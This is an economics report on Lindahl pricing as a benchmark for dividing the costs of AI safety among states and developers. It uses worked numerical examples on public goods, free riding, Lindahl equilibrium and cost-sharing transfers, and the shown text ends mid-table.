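# Lindahl pricing as a benchmark for sharing the costs of AI safety

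## AI safety as a public good that actors value differently

AI safety is work that lowers the chance of accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. People who pay nothing towards it often benefit as much as those who do. Lindahl pricing, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, is one way to divide the cost of a shared good like this. It charges each beneficiary in proportion to what one more unit of the good is worth to that beneficiary, and the charges add up to the cost. Economists use it mostly as a benchmark for judging the messier arrangements that governments actually reach. Only part of AI safety is a shared good in the required sense, so applying Lindahl pricing to it takes some groundwork.

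### What makes something a public good

Economists call something a public good when it is non-excludable, meaning that its benefits reach everyone whether or not they paid, and non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits Paul Samuelson with introducing non-rivalry in 1954 and Richard Musgrave with adding non-excludability in 1959. National defence is the standard example. An army that deters an invasion protects tax evaders along with everyone else, and protecting them takes nothing away from their neighbours. A bag of rice meets neither condition. A film in a cinema is non-rival but excludable, since the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. Sea fish are non-excludable but rival, since no other boat can catch a fish that one boat has landed.

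Everyone gets the same amount of a public good. Someone who wants twice as much national defence as her neighbour cannot buy the extra for herself, and the neighbour cannot give any up. People who value rice differently buy different quantities at the same price, but they all get the same quantity of defence, so only what they pay can vary with how much they value it.

The clearest public good in AI safety is a lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe. If a research programme cuts the yearly chance that an AI system helps somebody start a pandemic, every country benefits, including those that contributed nothing, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Repairs for software flaws are a less dramatic example. On 22 October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models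 uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A published repair for such a flaw protects any site that installs it, and one site's use of it does not prevent another's.

Published research can also be a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts scientific ideas as public goods unless a patent protects them, and distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which anyone can use, from a particular steam engine, which its owner can keep others from using. Similarly, a paper that explains how to test whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon is a public good, as is an evaluation method that laboratories share, but the computers and expert staff needed to run the test are not.

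### Where the Oxford Martin paper draws the line

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked whether and how the idea of a public good helps with the challenges of advanced AI, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. They distinguish the good itself, such as safe and controllable AI systems, from the tools that produce it. Nobody can be excluded from the good. Among the tools, computing power, research funding and specialised talent are scarce and easy to withhold, while the knowledge from safety research often behaves like a public good.

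When a developer builds a filter to block dangerous requests and keeps it proprietary, the filter is not a public good, because the developer can deny it to everyone else. But the reduction in worldwide risk it produces is a public good, because people benefit from it even without access to the filter. Who should pay for such safeguards is a harder question than who should pay for joint research, and this report addresses it later.

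Some knowledge makes AI systems both safer and more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which may improve oversight but may also make riskier applications possible. They classify monitoring tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response procedures, auditing tools and shutdown mechanisms as separable from capabilities. They classify technical alignment research (work on making systems pursue the goals people intend), reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems as entangled with capabilities. Evaluation falls into both groups because some evaluation frameworks themselves need sophisticated AI reasoning, so shared evaluation methods can't all be assumed to be separable.

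Entangled knowledge fits the definition of a public good once somebody publishes it, because anyone can use it and nobody uses it up. The difficulty arises before publication. A state or company that gains an edge from the knowledge keeps it only while its rivals lack the knowledge, and in that respect one actor's use comes at another's expense. Some actors would even pay to stop the knowledge spreading. A programme that many states fund jointly should therefore stick to the separable work, and the rest of this section assumes that it does.

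Blomquist and colleagues also warn that the phrase "global public good" may dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and states, whose systems create most of the risk. The warning is fair, since the fact that everyone benefits from safety does not settle who should pay for it.

### How much safety is worth buying

An actor's marginal willingness to pay is the most it would give for one more unit of a good. It depends on how much of the good there already is: the first safety team at an institute that has none is worth more than the fortieth. For an ordinary good like rice, one more bag is worth producing if some single buyer values it at more than it costs. One more unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and what it is worth to all of them together. The efficient amount is therefore the amount at which everyone's marginal willingness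 to pay, added together, equals the cost of one more unit. This is the Samuelson condition. For actors numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$ and an amount $G$ of the public good,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MWP}_i(G) = \text{MC}(G),$$

where $\text{MWP}_i$ is actor $i$'s marginal willingness to pay and $\text{MC}$ is the cost of one more unit. Below that amount, another unit is worth more to the group than it costs. Above it, the last unit was a waste, even if some individual member was glad to have it.

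The figures in the following example are invented and do not estimate what AI safety is worth to any real state or company. Three actors, A, B and C, could jointly fund a safety programme that costs $G$ billion dollars a year. The programme is worth $v \ln G$ to an actor, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and $v$ is 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. If $G$ is 1 or less, the programme is too small to achieve anything and is worth nothing.

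The logarithm implies diminishing returns. Each doubling of the programme is worth the same amount to a given actor (about 4.2 billion dollars a year to A, 2.1 to B and 0.7 to C), although it costs twice as much as the one before. The number $v$ combines every reason one actor might care more than another: more people to protect, more wealth, or a higher estimate of the risk. Much of the disagreement is about that estimate.

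With these valuations, marginal willingness to pay is the derivative of $v \ln G$, which is $v/G$. The Samuelson condition becomes

$$\frac{6}{G} + \frac{3}{G} + \frac{1}{G} = \frac{10}{G} = 1,$$

so the efficient programme has size 10. At that size one more dollar of safety is worth 60 cents to A, 30 cents to B and 10 cents to C, which comes to exactly the dollar it costs. The programme is worth $10 \ln 10$, or about 23.0 billion dollars a year, to the three of them together. After paying for it they are about 13.0 billion better off than with no programme.

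### What happens when each actor decides for itself

Now suppose there is no agreement, and each actor chooses its own contribution, taking the others' as given. The result is the voluntary outcome. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor can do better by changing its own contribution alone. A keeps paying until another dollar of safety is worth exactly a dollar to A, which happens when $6/G = 1$, so A stops at 6. At that level another dollar of safety is worth 50 cents to B and about 17 cents to C, so neither of them contributes.

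| Billions of dollars a year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one more unit at size 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Payment in the voluntary outcome | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the programme at size 6 | 10.75 | 5.38 | 1.79 |
| Value minus payment | 4.75 | 5.38 | 1.79 |
| Value of going from size 6 to size 10 | 3.06 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

B ends up better off than A, although A cares twice as much. The last row shows why voluntary payment falls short. Going from 6 to 10 units would cost 4 billion dollars and bring the group about 5.1 billion in value, a net gain of roughly 1.1 billion a year. But no single actor values the extra four units at 4 billion, since even A, who cares most, values them at only 3.06 billion.

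If B contributed a billion in this example, the programme would be no larger and B would be a billion poorer, because A wants a total of 6 billion and would cut its own payment to 5 billion. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, derived this pattern for computer systems whose reliability depends on the sum of several people's efforts. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, everyone else free rides (enjoys the result without paying), and the total is always below the efficient level. Varian also showed that when the actors are identical, adding more of them leaves the voluntary total unchanged while the efficient total rises.

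Such complete free riding depends on the assumption that a dollar matters equally to an actor no matter how much it has already spent. Real states have limited budgets, so B might well contribute something once spending on safety began to strain A's budget. Safety would still be underfunded, because each contributor stops when one more dollar spent on safety is worth just a dollar to itself. That dollar would also benefit the other actors, so its total value would exceed its cost and the group should spend more.

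Some textbook examples end with no public good at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100 and the station costs 150. Neither will build it alone, and each prefers to let the other pay, so it never gets built. Here, A cares enough to fund a sizeable programme whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues think powerful states might act this way on AI safety, for instance by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves. They add that great powers deciding alone may also intensify a race with one another, which would reduce the benefit.

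The example assumes that contributions add up, which suits a joint research fund reasonably well. But in some safety problems, protection is only as good as the least careful participant. Varian found that the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then determines the result for everyone. In the example, the outcome would depend more on C, which cares little about safety, than on A, which cares a lot.

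### Who is paying now

Real contributions are also uneven. On 24 October 2026 the British government set out around £600 million of funding, largely for defence against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). AFP reported that the package includes an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Some of this is a public good for Britain alone, but if the institute catches a dangerous model before release, it also protects people in countries that paid nothing towards it.

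OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, will provide up to £200 million of credits for using their own models in the biosecurity work, Reuters reported. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, since the companies only have to run the models. In TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says of the dangers from advanced AI that "No company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own". This is the public-goods argument, though Altman's company would gain if others paid more.

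Some governments may be asked to give up growth as well as money. Blomquist and colleagues note that developing countries may see safety requirements as slowing their own use of AI, much as they feared in climate negotiations that emissions limits would hold back their industry.

These contributions are not a reliable measure of how much each actor values the programme. B pays nothing in the voluntary outcome, even though the programme is worth 5.38 billion dollars a year to it. A government that spends little on AI safety may care little about it, or may expect others to fund it.

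The example rules out some simple ways of splitting the 10 billion cost of the efficient programme, but it doesn't settle who should pay what. If A paid all 10 billion, its net benefit would be 3.82 billion, less than the 4.75 billion it gets by funding only 6 billion. If the three split the cost equally, C would pay 3.33 billion for something worth 2.30 billion to it, and would be better off with no programme.

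## What a Lindahl share is and how it is calculated

### The problem Wicksell and Lindahl worked on

C would refuse an equal split of the 10 billion. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought that refusals like this should decide what a parliament spends and how it taxes. In an 1896 essay, he started from the principle, which he called value and countervalue, that nobody should pay more for a public service than it is worth to them. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas 2023) identifies his voting procedure as the new part. Parliament would vote on each item of spending together with a particular division of its cost, instead of settling taxes separately, and the item would need unanimous or nearly unanimous approval. Wicksell reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost must leave every party better off, so if nobody can find such a division, the project isn't worth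 the money.

Many ways of dividing the cost of the joint safety programme pass Wicksell's test, so the test alone does not determine what each party should pay. At size 10 the programme is worth 13.8 billion dollars a year to A, 6.9 billion to B and 2.3 billion to C, so any division that charges each of them less than its own figure is better for all three than having no programme. Payments of 4, 4 and 2 billion would pass, and so would payments of 6, 3 and 1 billion.

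In 1919 Wicksell's student Erik Lindahl took up the question of how to divide the cost of public services. In *Just Taxation* (1958), the English translation of his work, Lindahl supposes that there are two groups of taxpayers, one fairly well off and one fairly poor. Everyone within a group pays the same price for public services, and the problem is to set the two groups' prices relative to each other. Roemer and Silvestre (2023) note in *Kant and Lindahl* that both Wicksell and Lindahl had parliamentary negotiation in mind. The theory's original setting was therefore closer to talks between governments than to a market.

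### Personal prices that make everyone want the same amount

In the modern version of Lindahl's idea, each actor faces its own price per unit of the public good and says how much of the good it would like at that price. The prices are right when they add up to the cost of a unit and everybody names the same amount. To put this formally, let actor $i$ have income $w_i$, and let $u_i(x_i, G)$ be its satisfaction when it has $x_i$ left to spend on other things and the public good has size $G$. If each unit costs $c$, a Lindahl equilibrium is a set of prices $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and an amount $G^*$ such that

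$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = c \quad \text{and} \quad G^* \text{ maximises } u_i(w_i - p_i G,\; G) \text{ for every actor } i.$$

An actor's Lindahl share is $p_i/c$. A unit costs one dollar in the running example, so prices and shares are the same numbers there.

The prices must differ from actor to actor, because everybody has to live with the same quantity and they value it differently.

In the example, another dollar of safety is worth $v/G$ to an actor. At a price of $p$, the actor wants a larger programme as long as $v/G$ is above $p$, so its preferred size is $G = v/p$. At a price of 50 cents, A would want a programme of size 12. The table applies this rule to three sets of prices, each adding up to one dollar.

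| Prices for A, B and C (dollars) | A wants | B wants | C wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 15 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The middle row holds the prices that go with payments of 4, 4 and 2 billion. All three actors would accept that package over nothing, but they would still disagree about whether the programme should be bigger or smaller. At the prices in the last row, they all want the same amount $G$, which requires each price to be $v/G$. The prices have to add up to 1, so $10/G = 1$, the same equation that gave the efficient size. This gives $G = 10$ and prices of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so A pays 6 billion, B pays 3 billion and C pays 1 billion. After these payments, the net benefit is 7.8 billion for A, 3.9 billion for B and 1.3 billion for C.

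The same steps work for valuations of a different shape. *Lindahl Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Arizona, describes five homeowners on a lake who want to spray against mosquitoes at 40 dollars a tank. When they spray $x$ tanks a week, one more tank is worth $30 - x$ dollars to the homeowner who values it most and $27 - x$, $24 - x$, $21 - x$ and $18 - x$ to the others. No one values even the first tank at 40 dollars, so none of them would buy any alone. Together they value another tank at $120 - 5x$ dollars, which equals 40 when $x$ is 16. The Lindahl prices are what the sixteenth tank is worth to each of them: 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2 dollars. If the homeowners' association charges these prices per tank and asks each homeowner how much spray she wants in total, they all answer 16, and the association collects what the spraying costs.

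### Why the result is efficient

An actor that can choose any amount at its own price keeps asking for more until another unit is worth no more to it than the price. At the amount it settles on, its marginal willingness to pay therefore equals its price:

$$\text{MWP}_i(G^*) = p_i.$$

This holds for every actor at the same amount $G^*$, so the equations can be added together:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MWP}_i(G^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = c.$$

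This is the Samuelson condition. Setting the prices so that they cover the cost also leads the actors to ask for the efficient amount.

A more general argument shows that no other arrangement can make one actor better off than in the equilibrium without making another worse off. Suppose somebody proposes a programme of a different size, with a different division of the cost, that one actor prefers and nobody minds. The actor that prefers it could not have afforded it at its own Lindahl price, or it would have asked for it already. So the proposed programme valued at that actor's price, plus the money the proposal would leave it, comes to more than its income. For every other actor, the same sum at its own price is at least its income. Because the personal prices add up to the unit cost, adding these sums together gives the cost of the programme plus all the money left over. This total is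 more than the group's income, so the proposal is impossible.

Each actor also does at least as well as it would with no programme, since it could have asked for zero and paid nothing. But it may not do as well as in the voluntary outcome, where B benefits from six units that A has paid for.

The Lindahl shares are not the only efficient way to divide the cost. In the running example, a dollar matters equally to everyone however much they have spent, so any division of the 10 billion is efficient as long as the programme has size 10, even the equal split that C would refuse. At Lindahl prices, everyone also wants the programme to be that size.

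### When an equilibrium exists, and when there is only one

Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2006), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Some Comparative Statics for Ratio- and Lindahl Equilibria*, prove that there is exactly one Lindahl equilibrium, using a method much like the calculation above. For each possible amount of the public good, they find the share of the cost at which each actor would ask for exactly that amount. This share falls as the amount rises. They then add up the actors' shares, which in the running example gives $10/G$. The total is above 1 for small programmes, so the actors would together pay more than the full cost, and below 1 for large ones. Since the total falls steadily as the amount rises, it equals 1 at only one amount, which is the Lindahl equilibrium.

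The proof requires four conditions. The amount of money each actor would give up for another unit of the good must fall as the actor gets more of the good and has less money. Richer actors must not want less of the good than poorer ones with the same tastes. Extra units must not get cheaper as the programme grows. The total must start above 1, because otherwise the actors would not pay for even a very small programme.

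The running example violates the condition that willingness to pay falls as the programme grows, since the programme is worth nothing until it passes size 1 and then becomes valuable. This causes no problem here, because the only other possible equilibrium has no programme, and A would want a programme of size 6 even if it had to pay the whole cost itself. A programme that needed several billion dollars before it did any good could be a more serious problem, because an actor might want either a large programme or none, and switch between the two when its price changed slightly.

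The condition about costs matters for research, which often needs expensive computers and staff before it produces anything. If the first 2 billion dollars only set the programme up, prices that add up to the cost of one additional unit will not cover that amount.

Rising costs create the opposite problem. Suppose that a programme of size $G$ costs $G^2/20$ billion. The efficient size is still 10, where another unit costs one dollar, and the prices are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These prices bring in 10 billion dollars, but the programme costs 5 billion, so the supplier makes a profit of 5 billion. The alternative is to treat the prices as shares of the total cost. A then pays 60 per cent (3 billion), B pays 30 per cent (1.5 billion) and C pays 10 per cent (0.5 billion), and all three still want a programme of size 10. Economists call this a ratio equilibrium. Nouweland (2015), in *Lindahl and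 Equilibrium*, argues that it is closer to what Lindahl wrote in 1919 than the modern definition of Lindahl equilibrium is. The two are identical when every unit costs the same.

There can also be more than one Lindahl equilibrium when actors cannot pay one another in real money, for example if governments had to choose between rival safety standards with no budget attached. In *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2020) give every member of a group the same amount of token money to spend on the available options at personal prices. If a town is evenly divided between two projects, the members of each camp can face a price of 2 tokens for the project they like and nothing for the other. With one token each, they all buy a half chance of each project, and the town tosses a coin. Such equilibria always exist and are efficient, but there may be several. If Ann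 and Bob share a chocolate cake and a peanut butter cake, and Bob is allergic to peanuts, one equilibrium gives Ann the peanut butter cake and half of the chocolate cake, and another gives Bob all of the chocolate cake.

### Paying for the last unit, not for the whole benefit

Under Lindahl pricing, each actor pays according to what one more unit of the programme is worth to it at the efficient size, not according to its total benefit. The actor that gains most may therefore not pay the most, since an actor can gain a great deal from a programme while valuing the last dollar spent on it very little.

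Another example with invented figures has two states, P and Q. P mostly wants a basic warning service for AI incidents, so it values the first few billion dollars of spending highly and later spending very little. Q has a large AI industry and keeps finding uses for more testing.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one more unit at size $G$ (dollars) | $2.2 - 0.2G$ | $1.2 - 0.04G$ |
| Value of one more unit at size 10 (dollars) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
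| Value of the whole programme at size 10 (billions) | 12 | 10 |
| Lindahl payment (billions) | 2 | 8 |
| Value minus payment (billions) | 10 | 2 |

The efficient size is 10, because at that size P values another dollar of safety at 20 cents and Q values it at 80 cents, which together equal the dollar spent. P gains more from the programme than Q does, yet pays only a fifth of the cost. Anich and Van Essen (2025) point out in *Just Lindahl Taxation* that such results can offend our sense of justice.

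If P and Q were charged in proportion to their total benefits, they would again disagree about the programme's size. P's price would be about 55 cents and Q's about 45 cents. At those prices, P would want a programme of size 8.3 and Q one of size 18.6.

This distinction does not show up for A, B and C because their valuations are all multiples of the same curve, $\ln G$. A therefore gets 60 per cent of both the total benefit and the benefit from the last dollar. A negotiator who estimated only the total benefits would get the right shares for A, B and C, but badly wrong ones for P and Q.

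### Income counts as well as taste

A state may be willing to pay more for safety because it worries more about AI, or simply because it has more money. To see the effect of money alone, suppose that A, B and C have identical tastes and that their yearly incomes are 600, 300 and 100 billion dollars. Each has the satisfaction function

$$u(x, G) = x^{0.99}\, G^{0.01},$$

which economists call Cobb-Douglas. An actor with this function spends a fixed fraction of its income on each good whatever the prices are, and here it spends 1 per cent on safety. (Maximising $0.99 \ln(w - pG) + 0.01 \ln G$ gives $pG = 0.01w$.) So at a price of $p$ it wants $0.01w/p$ units. If all three are to want the same $G$, their prices must be $6/G$, $3/G$ and $1/G$, and the prices add up to 1 when $G$ is 10.

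The programme, the prices and the payments of 6, 3 and 1 billion are the same as before. A still pays 60 per cent, but now because it is six times as rich as C, whereas in the original example it was because A values safety six times as much as C does. Nobody could distinguish the two cases by looking at the shares alone, although many people would feel differently about them.

When the value of safety depends on income, a rise in one actor's income helps the others. If A's income grew to 1,000 billion, A would pay 10 billion and the programme would grow to size 14. B and C would still pay 3 billion and 1 billion, for a programme 40 per cent larger. Buchholz and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one actor becomes richer or comes to care more about the good, or if a new actor joins, the Lindahl amount rises and every existing actor whose income and preferences have not changed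 is better off. In the original example, a fourth actor with a $v$ of 2 would raise the programme from 10 to 12 and cut B's price from 30 cents to 25. A rise in income would have no such effect in that example, because the value of safety there does not depend on how much money an actor has. If A became richer, it would spend all the extra money on other things.

The strong link between income and payment comes from the Cobb-Douglas function, under which willingness to pay rises in proportion to income. If willingness to pay rose more slowly, rich states would pay a smaller fraction of their incomes than poor ones.

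### When more of the good does harm

Some actors may want less of a public good than others, or none at all. The least keen of the five homeowners on the lake values another tank of spray at $18 - x$ dollars, so if the association were spraying more than 18 tanks, she would pay to have less. Her marginal willingness to pay would be negative, and so would her Lindahl price. An actor with a negative price receives money for each unit instead of paying.

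Add a state D to the running example, and suppose that D expects the programme's rules to slow its own use of AI. A programme of size $G$ costs D a loss of $G^2/64$ billion dollars a year, which means that each extra unit does it more harm than the one before. Another unit is worth $-G/32$ to D, and the Samuelson condition becomes

$$\frac{10}{G} - \frac{G}{32} = 1,$$

which gives $G = 8$. The prices are 0.75 for A, 0.375 for B, 0.125 for C and $-0.25$ for D. A, B and C pay 6, 3 and 1 billion as before, but only 8 billion of it goes into the programme and the other 2 billion goes to D.

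D loses only 1 billion in total, so it comes out 1 billion ahead, because its price reflects the harm done by the last unit and the earlier units did less harm. This gives other states a reason to exaggerate how much a safety programme would hurt them.

Harm can also prevent an equilibrium from existing. Buchholz and colleagues assume that all their actors want more of the good, so their proof does not cover D. Suppose that the first few rules did most of the damage to D and that further rules added less and less. Then no payment per unit would make D want a programme of moderate size, because after the worst of the damage it would want the programme to grow without limit to keep collecting payments.

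### Three ways to put the shares into effect

*Lindahl pricing, three ways* (Chan and Dinelli, 2021) shows that three different-looking policies lead to the same programme and the same payments. All three use the shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

Under a quantity rule, each actor must provide a fixed share of the total, which is 60 per cent for A, 30 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C. In the voluntary outcome, A would cut its own spending if B contributed. Under the quantity rule, the others must instead add nine dollars whenever C adds one, so C's dollar buys ten dollars of safety. When the programme has size 10, each of those ten dollars is worth 10 cents to C, so C wants to stop at that size.

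Under a price policy with a single payer, one actor buys the whole programme at a reduced price and the others fund the reduction. A could order all ten units at 60 cents on the dollar, with B sending it 3 billion and C sending it 1 billion. The choice of payer doesn't change each actor's net contribution. If C hosted the programme, it would order ten units at 10 cents on the dollar and receive 9 billion from the others.

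Under personal prices with matching transfers, each actor buys some units itself, and the others must reimburse it for their shares of the cost. Suppose that A's agencies buy five units, B's buy three and C's buy two. A pays 60 cents on the dollar for its own five units, or 3 billion, and another 3 billion towards the five units that B and C buy, for a total of 6 billion. B pays 3 billion in total and C pays 1 billion. These totals would be the same if A's agencies bought nine units and B's bought one. The transfers cancel out, so the group needs no common treasury, but it does need a way to make every actor pay for the others' purchases, which is harder to arrange among states than among taxpayers.

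Chan and Dinelli cite Danziger and Schnytzer, who showed that actors might reach these prices without a central authority by first announcing how much they will subsidise one another and then deciding how much to buy. Chan and Dinelli also point out that the quantity rule works poorly when units differ in cost. If the first unit is cheap and the last is expensive, telling C to supply one unit in ten does not determine how much C pays.

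The three policies match only when the shares are right, and Chan and Dinelli leave open what happens when they are wrong. In the running example with equal shares, a single payer decides the size of the programme for everyone. As the payer, A would order 18 units, whereas C would order 3. If A is the payer, C has to pay 6 billion dollars for a programme worth 2.9 billion to it. Under the quantity rule, the three actors would fail to agree on a total.

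### Samuelson's complaint

In 1955 Paul Samuelson wrote that "there is something circular and unsatisfactory" about Lindahl's construction. The prices of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 illustrate the circularity, because they were calculated from the actors' valuations at the efficient size of the programme. Anyone who knew those valuations could have worked out the efficient size of ten units directly, so the prices help to divide the cost but not to decide how much to buy. In the market for rice, by contrast, sellers who run out can raise their price without knowing what rice is worth to any of their customers.

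Buchholz and colleagues think Samuelson's diagram caused part of the problem. He added up curves that hold each person's satisfaction fixed, and these differ from the demand curves Lindahl needed unless income has no effect on what people want. Adding up the demand curves instead gives the equilibrium without circular reasoning, but we still have to find out what each person's demand curve is.

An organiser might find the shares by trial and error. It could begin by charging each actor a third of the cost, hear that A wants 18 units, B wants 9 and C wants 3, then raise A's price, lower C's and ask again until all three asked for 10. *Lindahl Equilibrium* describes a spraying firm that adjusts its prices to homeowners in this way. The method works if every actor answers honestly and treats its price as fixed, but Samuelson thought it unrealistic to expect people to treat such prices as fixed.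 C can lower its price by asking for less because it is the only customer paying that price, whereas someone buying rice is one customer among thousands and cannot.

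## Which costs are shared: joint research, safeguards at each developer, and the place of firms

Lindahl prices determine what each actor pays, but not who does the work. In AI safety, an actor's share of the cost can differ widely from its share of the work, because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable models while people everywhere bear the risk.

Suppose that each of the ten units in the joint programme costs 1 billion dollars, except that C's universities can do four of them for 700 million each. C should do those four, which cuts the cost of the programme from 10 billion dollars to 8.8 billion. The last unit still costs 1 billion, so the efficient size and the shares stay the same, and A pays 5.28 billion, B 2.64 billion and C 0.88 billion. C's universities spend 2.8 billion, of which 1.92 billion comes from A and B. C therefore does 40 per cent of the work and bears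 10 per cent of the cost. If C had to pay for everything its universities did, it would refuse, since each unit would cost it 700 million and be worth about 100 million to it.

### How separate efforts combine

Who should do the work depends on how the efforts made in different places add up to protection for everyone. If $g_j$ is the effort at place $j$, the amount $G$ that everyone gets could be any of these:

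$$G = g_1 + \dots + g_n, \qquad G = \min(g_1, \dots, g_n), \qquad G = \max(g_1, \dots, g_n).$$

The sum fits joint research, as the running example assumes. The minimum fits a dyke, since water comes over its lowest point. It also fits security at frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from any of them. The maximum fits problems that need solving only once, such as a flaw in PHP, since a second repair adds nothing to a good one.

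When the result depends on the best single effort, the capable laboratory with the lowest costs should do the work and the others should help pay for it. In another invented example, a method for detecting dangerous abilities in a model is worth 6 billion dollars to A, 3 billion to B and 1 billion to C. A's laboratory could develop it for 5 billion and B's for 4 billion. If each state funds only its own laboratory, A develops the method, because it is worth more to A than it costs, and B waits for it. Under an agreement to share the cost in proportion to benefit, B's laboratory does the work for 4 billion, of which A pays 2.4 billion, B 1.2 billion and C 0.4 billion. This saves the group 1 billion, but B would have been better off waiting, since it would have had the method for nothing.

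Because research can fail, it can be worth funding more than one team. If each team costs 2 billion and has an even chance of success, the first is worth 5 billion to the group. A second raises the chance of at least one success from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth another 2.5 billion, so the group should fund it too. A third would add only 1.25 billion, less than it costs.

### Two developers that must both be secure

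Now suppose that two developers, one in A and one in B, each need a 4-billion-dollar safeguard against theft. The two safeguards together are worth 6 billion to A, 3 billion to B and 1 billion to C. Either one alone is worth nothing, because thieves would go to the unprotected developer.

The pair of safeguards is worth 10 billion and costs 8 billion, so the group should buy it. But if each state pays for the developer on its own territory, B has to spend 4 billion on something worth 3 billion to it. B refuses, and then A has no reason to protect its own developer either. A could solve this by giving B between 1 and 2 billion, which would leave both at least as well off as without the safeguards.

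Proportional prices split the 8 billion into 4.8 billion for A, 2.4 billion for B and 0.8 billion for C. A spends 4 billion at home and sends the other 0.8 billion to B's developer. Together with 2.4 billion from B and 0.8 billion from C, this covers the 4 billion cost of that developer's safeguard. A's taxpayers may dislike subsidising a foreign competitor, but the safeguard at home is useless without the one abroad.

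Each actor can choose only between both safeguards and neither, so it accepts any price up to its full valuation. Any payments that add up to 8 billion and do not exceed the actors' respective valuations of 6, 3 and 1 billion are therefore Lindahl prices. The table gives three examples.

| Billions of dollars | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the pair | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Payments in proportion to value | 4.80 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
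| Payments that give everyone the same net gain | 5.33 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| Payments if C contributes nothing | 5 | 3 | 0 |

In the joint research programme, the value each participant placed on the last dollar spent determined its price. An all-or-nothing good has no such last dollar, so the negotiators must divide the cost by some other rule, such as proportional payment.

The prices become unique again if security comes in degrees. Let $G$ be the security level of the less secure of two developers, let states A, B and C value that level at $6 \ln G$, $3 \ln G$ and $\ln G$ billion dollars, and let each additional level cost 1 billion dollars per developer. Raising the minimum by one level then costs 2 billion, so the Samuelson condition is $10/G = 2$ and the efficient level is 5. The prices per level are 1.2 billion for A, 0.6 billion for B and 0.2 billion for C. If a third developer reaches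 the frontier, the cost of a level rises to 3 billion and the efficient level falls to about 3.3. The three states still pay 10 billion in total but get less security, so a new frontier developer makes everyone who wants a secure frontier worse off.

### When the weakest developer matters most but not exclusively

It is an extreme assumption that overall safety equals the minimum across developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that race to build a powerful system and split their computing power between performance and safety. In the main version, each developer has its own chance of causing a disaster, and the world is safe only if none of them does, so their chances of avoiding disaster multiply. A safeguard therefore adds less when rivals are careless, but it still adds something. If two developers are each 90 per cent safe, the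 world is 81 per cent safe, and raising one of them to 99 per cent adds 8.1 percentage points. If the other developer is only 50 per cent safe, the same improvement adds 4.5 points.

In another version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, so safety at each developer counts in proportion to its chance of winning. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance and the other developer 20 per cent, making the leader 9 points safer adds 7.2 points to everyone's safety, while the same improvement at the other developer adds 1.8. A state that wanted to fund safeguards abroad would need to know which version is closer to the truth, which depends partly on whether systems can do serious harm before they are the best in the world.

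The model also gives a reason to be careful about how money reaches a developer. Jensen and colleagues calculated the effect of subsidising computing power for one of two competitors. When better performance makes safety harder to achieve, a moderate subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the developer spends part of the saving on going faster. A very large subsidy makes the world safer, since the rivals can no longer compete and the winner is free to be careful. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often makes things worse. These results come from numerical solutions of a stylised contest, not from data about companies, but they suggest that A should pay directly for B's safeguard and check that it exists, instead of giving B's developer cash or cheap computing power. Even then, the payment may free some of the developer's own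 money for the race.

### The same division for emissions

Climate negotiators face a similar separation between work and payment. A factory in one country can cut emissions cheaply, while the countries that gain most from the cut may be elsewhere. The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed transfers that deal with this. Each country cuts its emissions from the level it would choose without an agreement to the efficient level, and the cut costs it some output. The countries then add up these costs and divide the total in proportion to what each would pay for slightly cleaner air, which is the same as its marginal damage from pollution. In the notation of the earlier sections, with $C_j$ for the cost that country $j$ incurs, country $i$ ends up bearing

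$$\frac{\text{MWP}_i}{\sum_j \text{MWP}_j} \times \sum_j C_j.$$

A country that has incurred more than its share of the costs receives the difference, and a country that has incurred less pays it. The same formula applies to the two safeguards above. A incurred costs of 4 billion dollars and its share is 4.8 billion, so it pays 0.8 billion. B also incurred 4 billion, but its share is 2.4 billion, so it receives 1.6 billion. C incurred nothing and pays its full share of 0.8 billion.

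Unlike ordinary Lindahl payments, the Chander-Tulkens transfers divide only the cost of going beyond what countries would have done anyway. In the joint research programme, A would have funded six units alone, so the transfers divide only the last 4 billion dollars.

| Billions of dollars a year | A | B | C |
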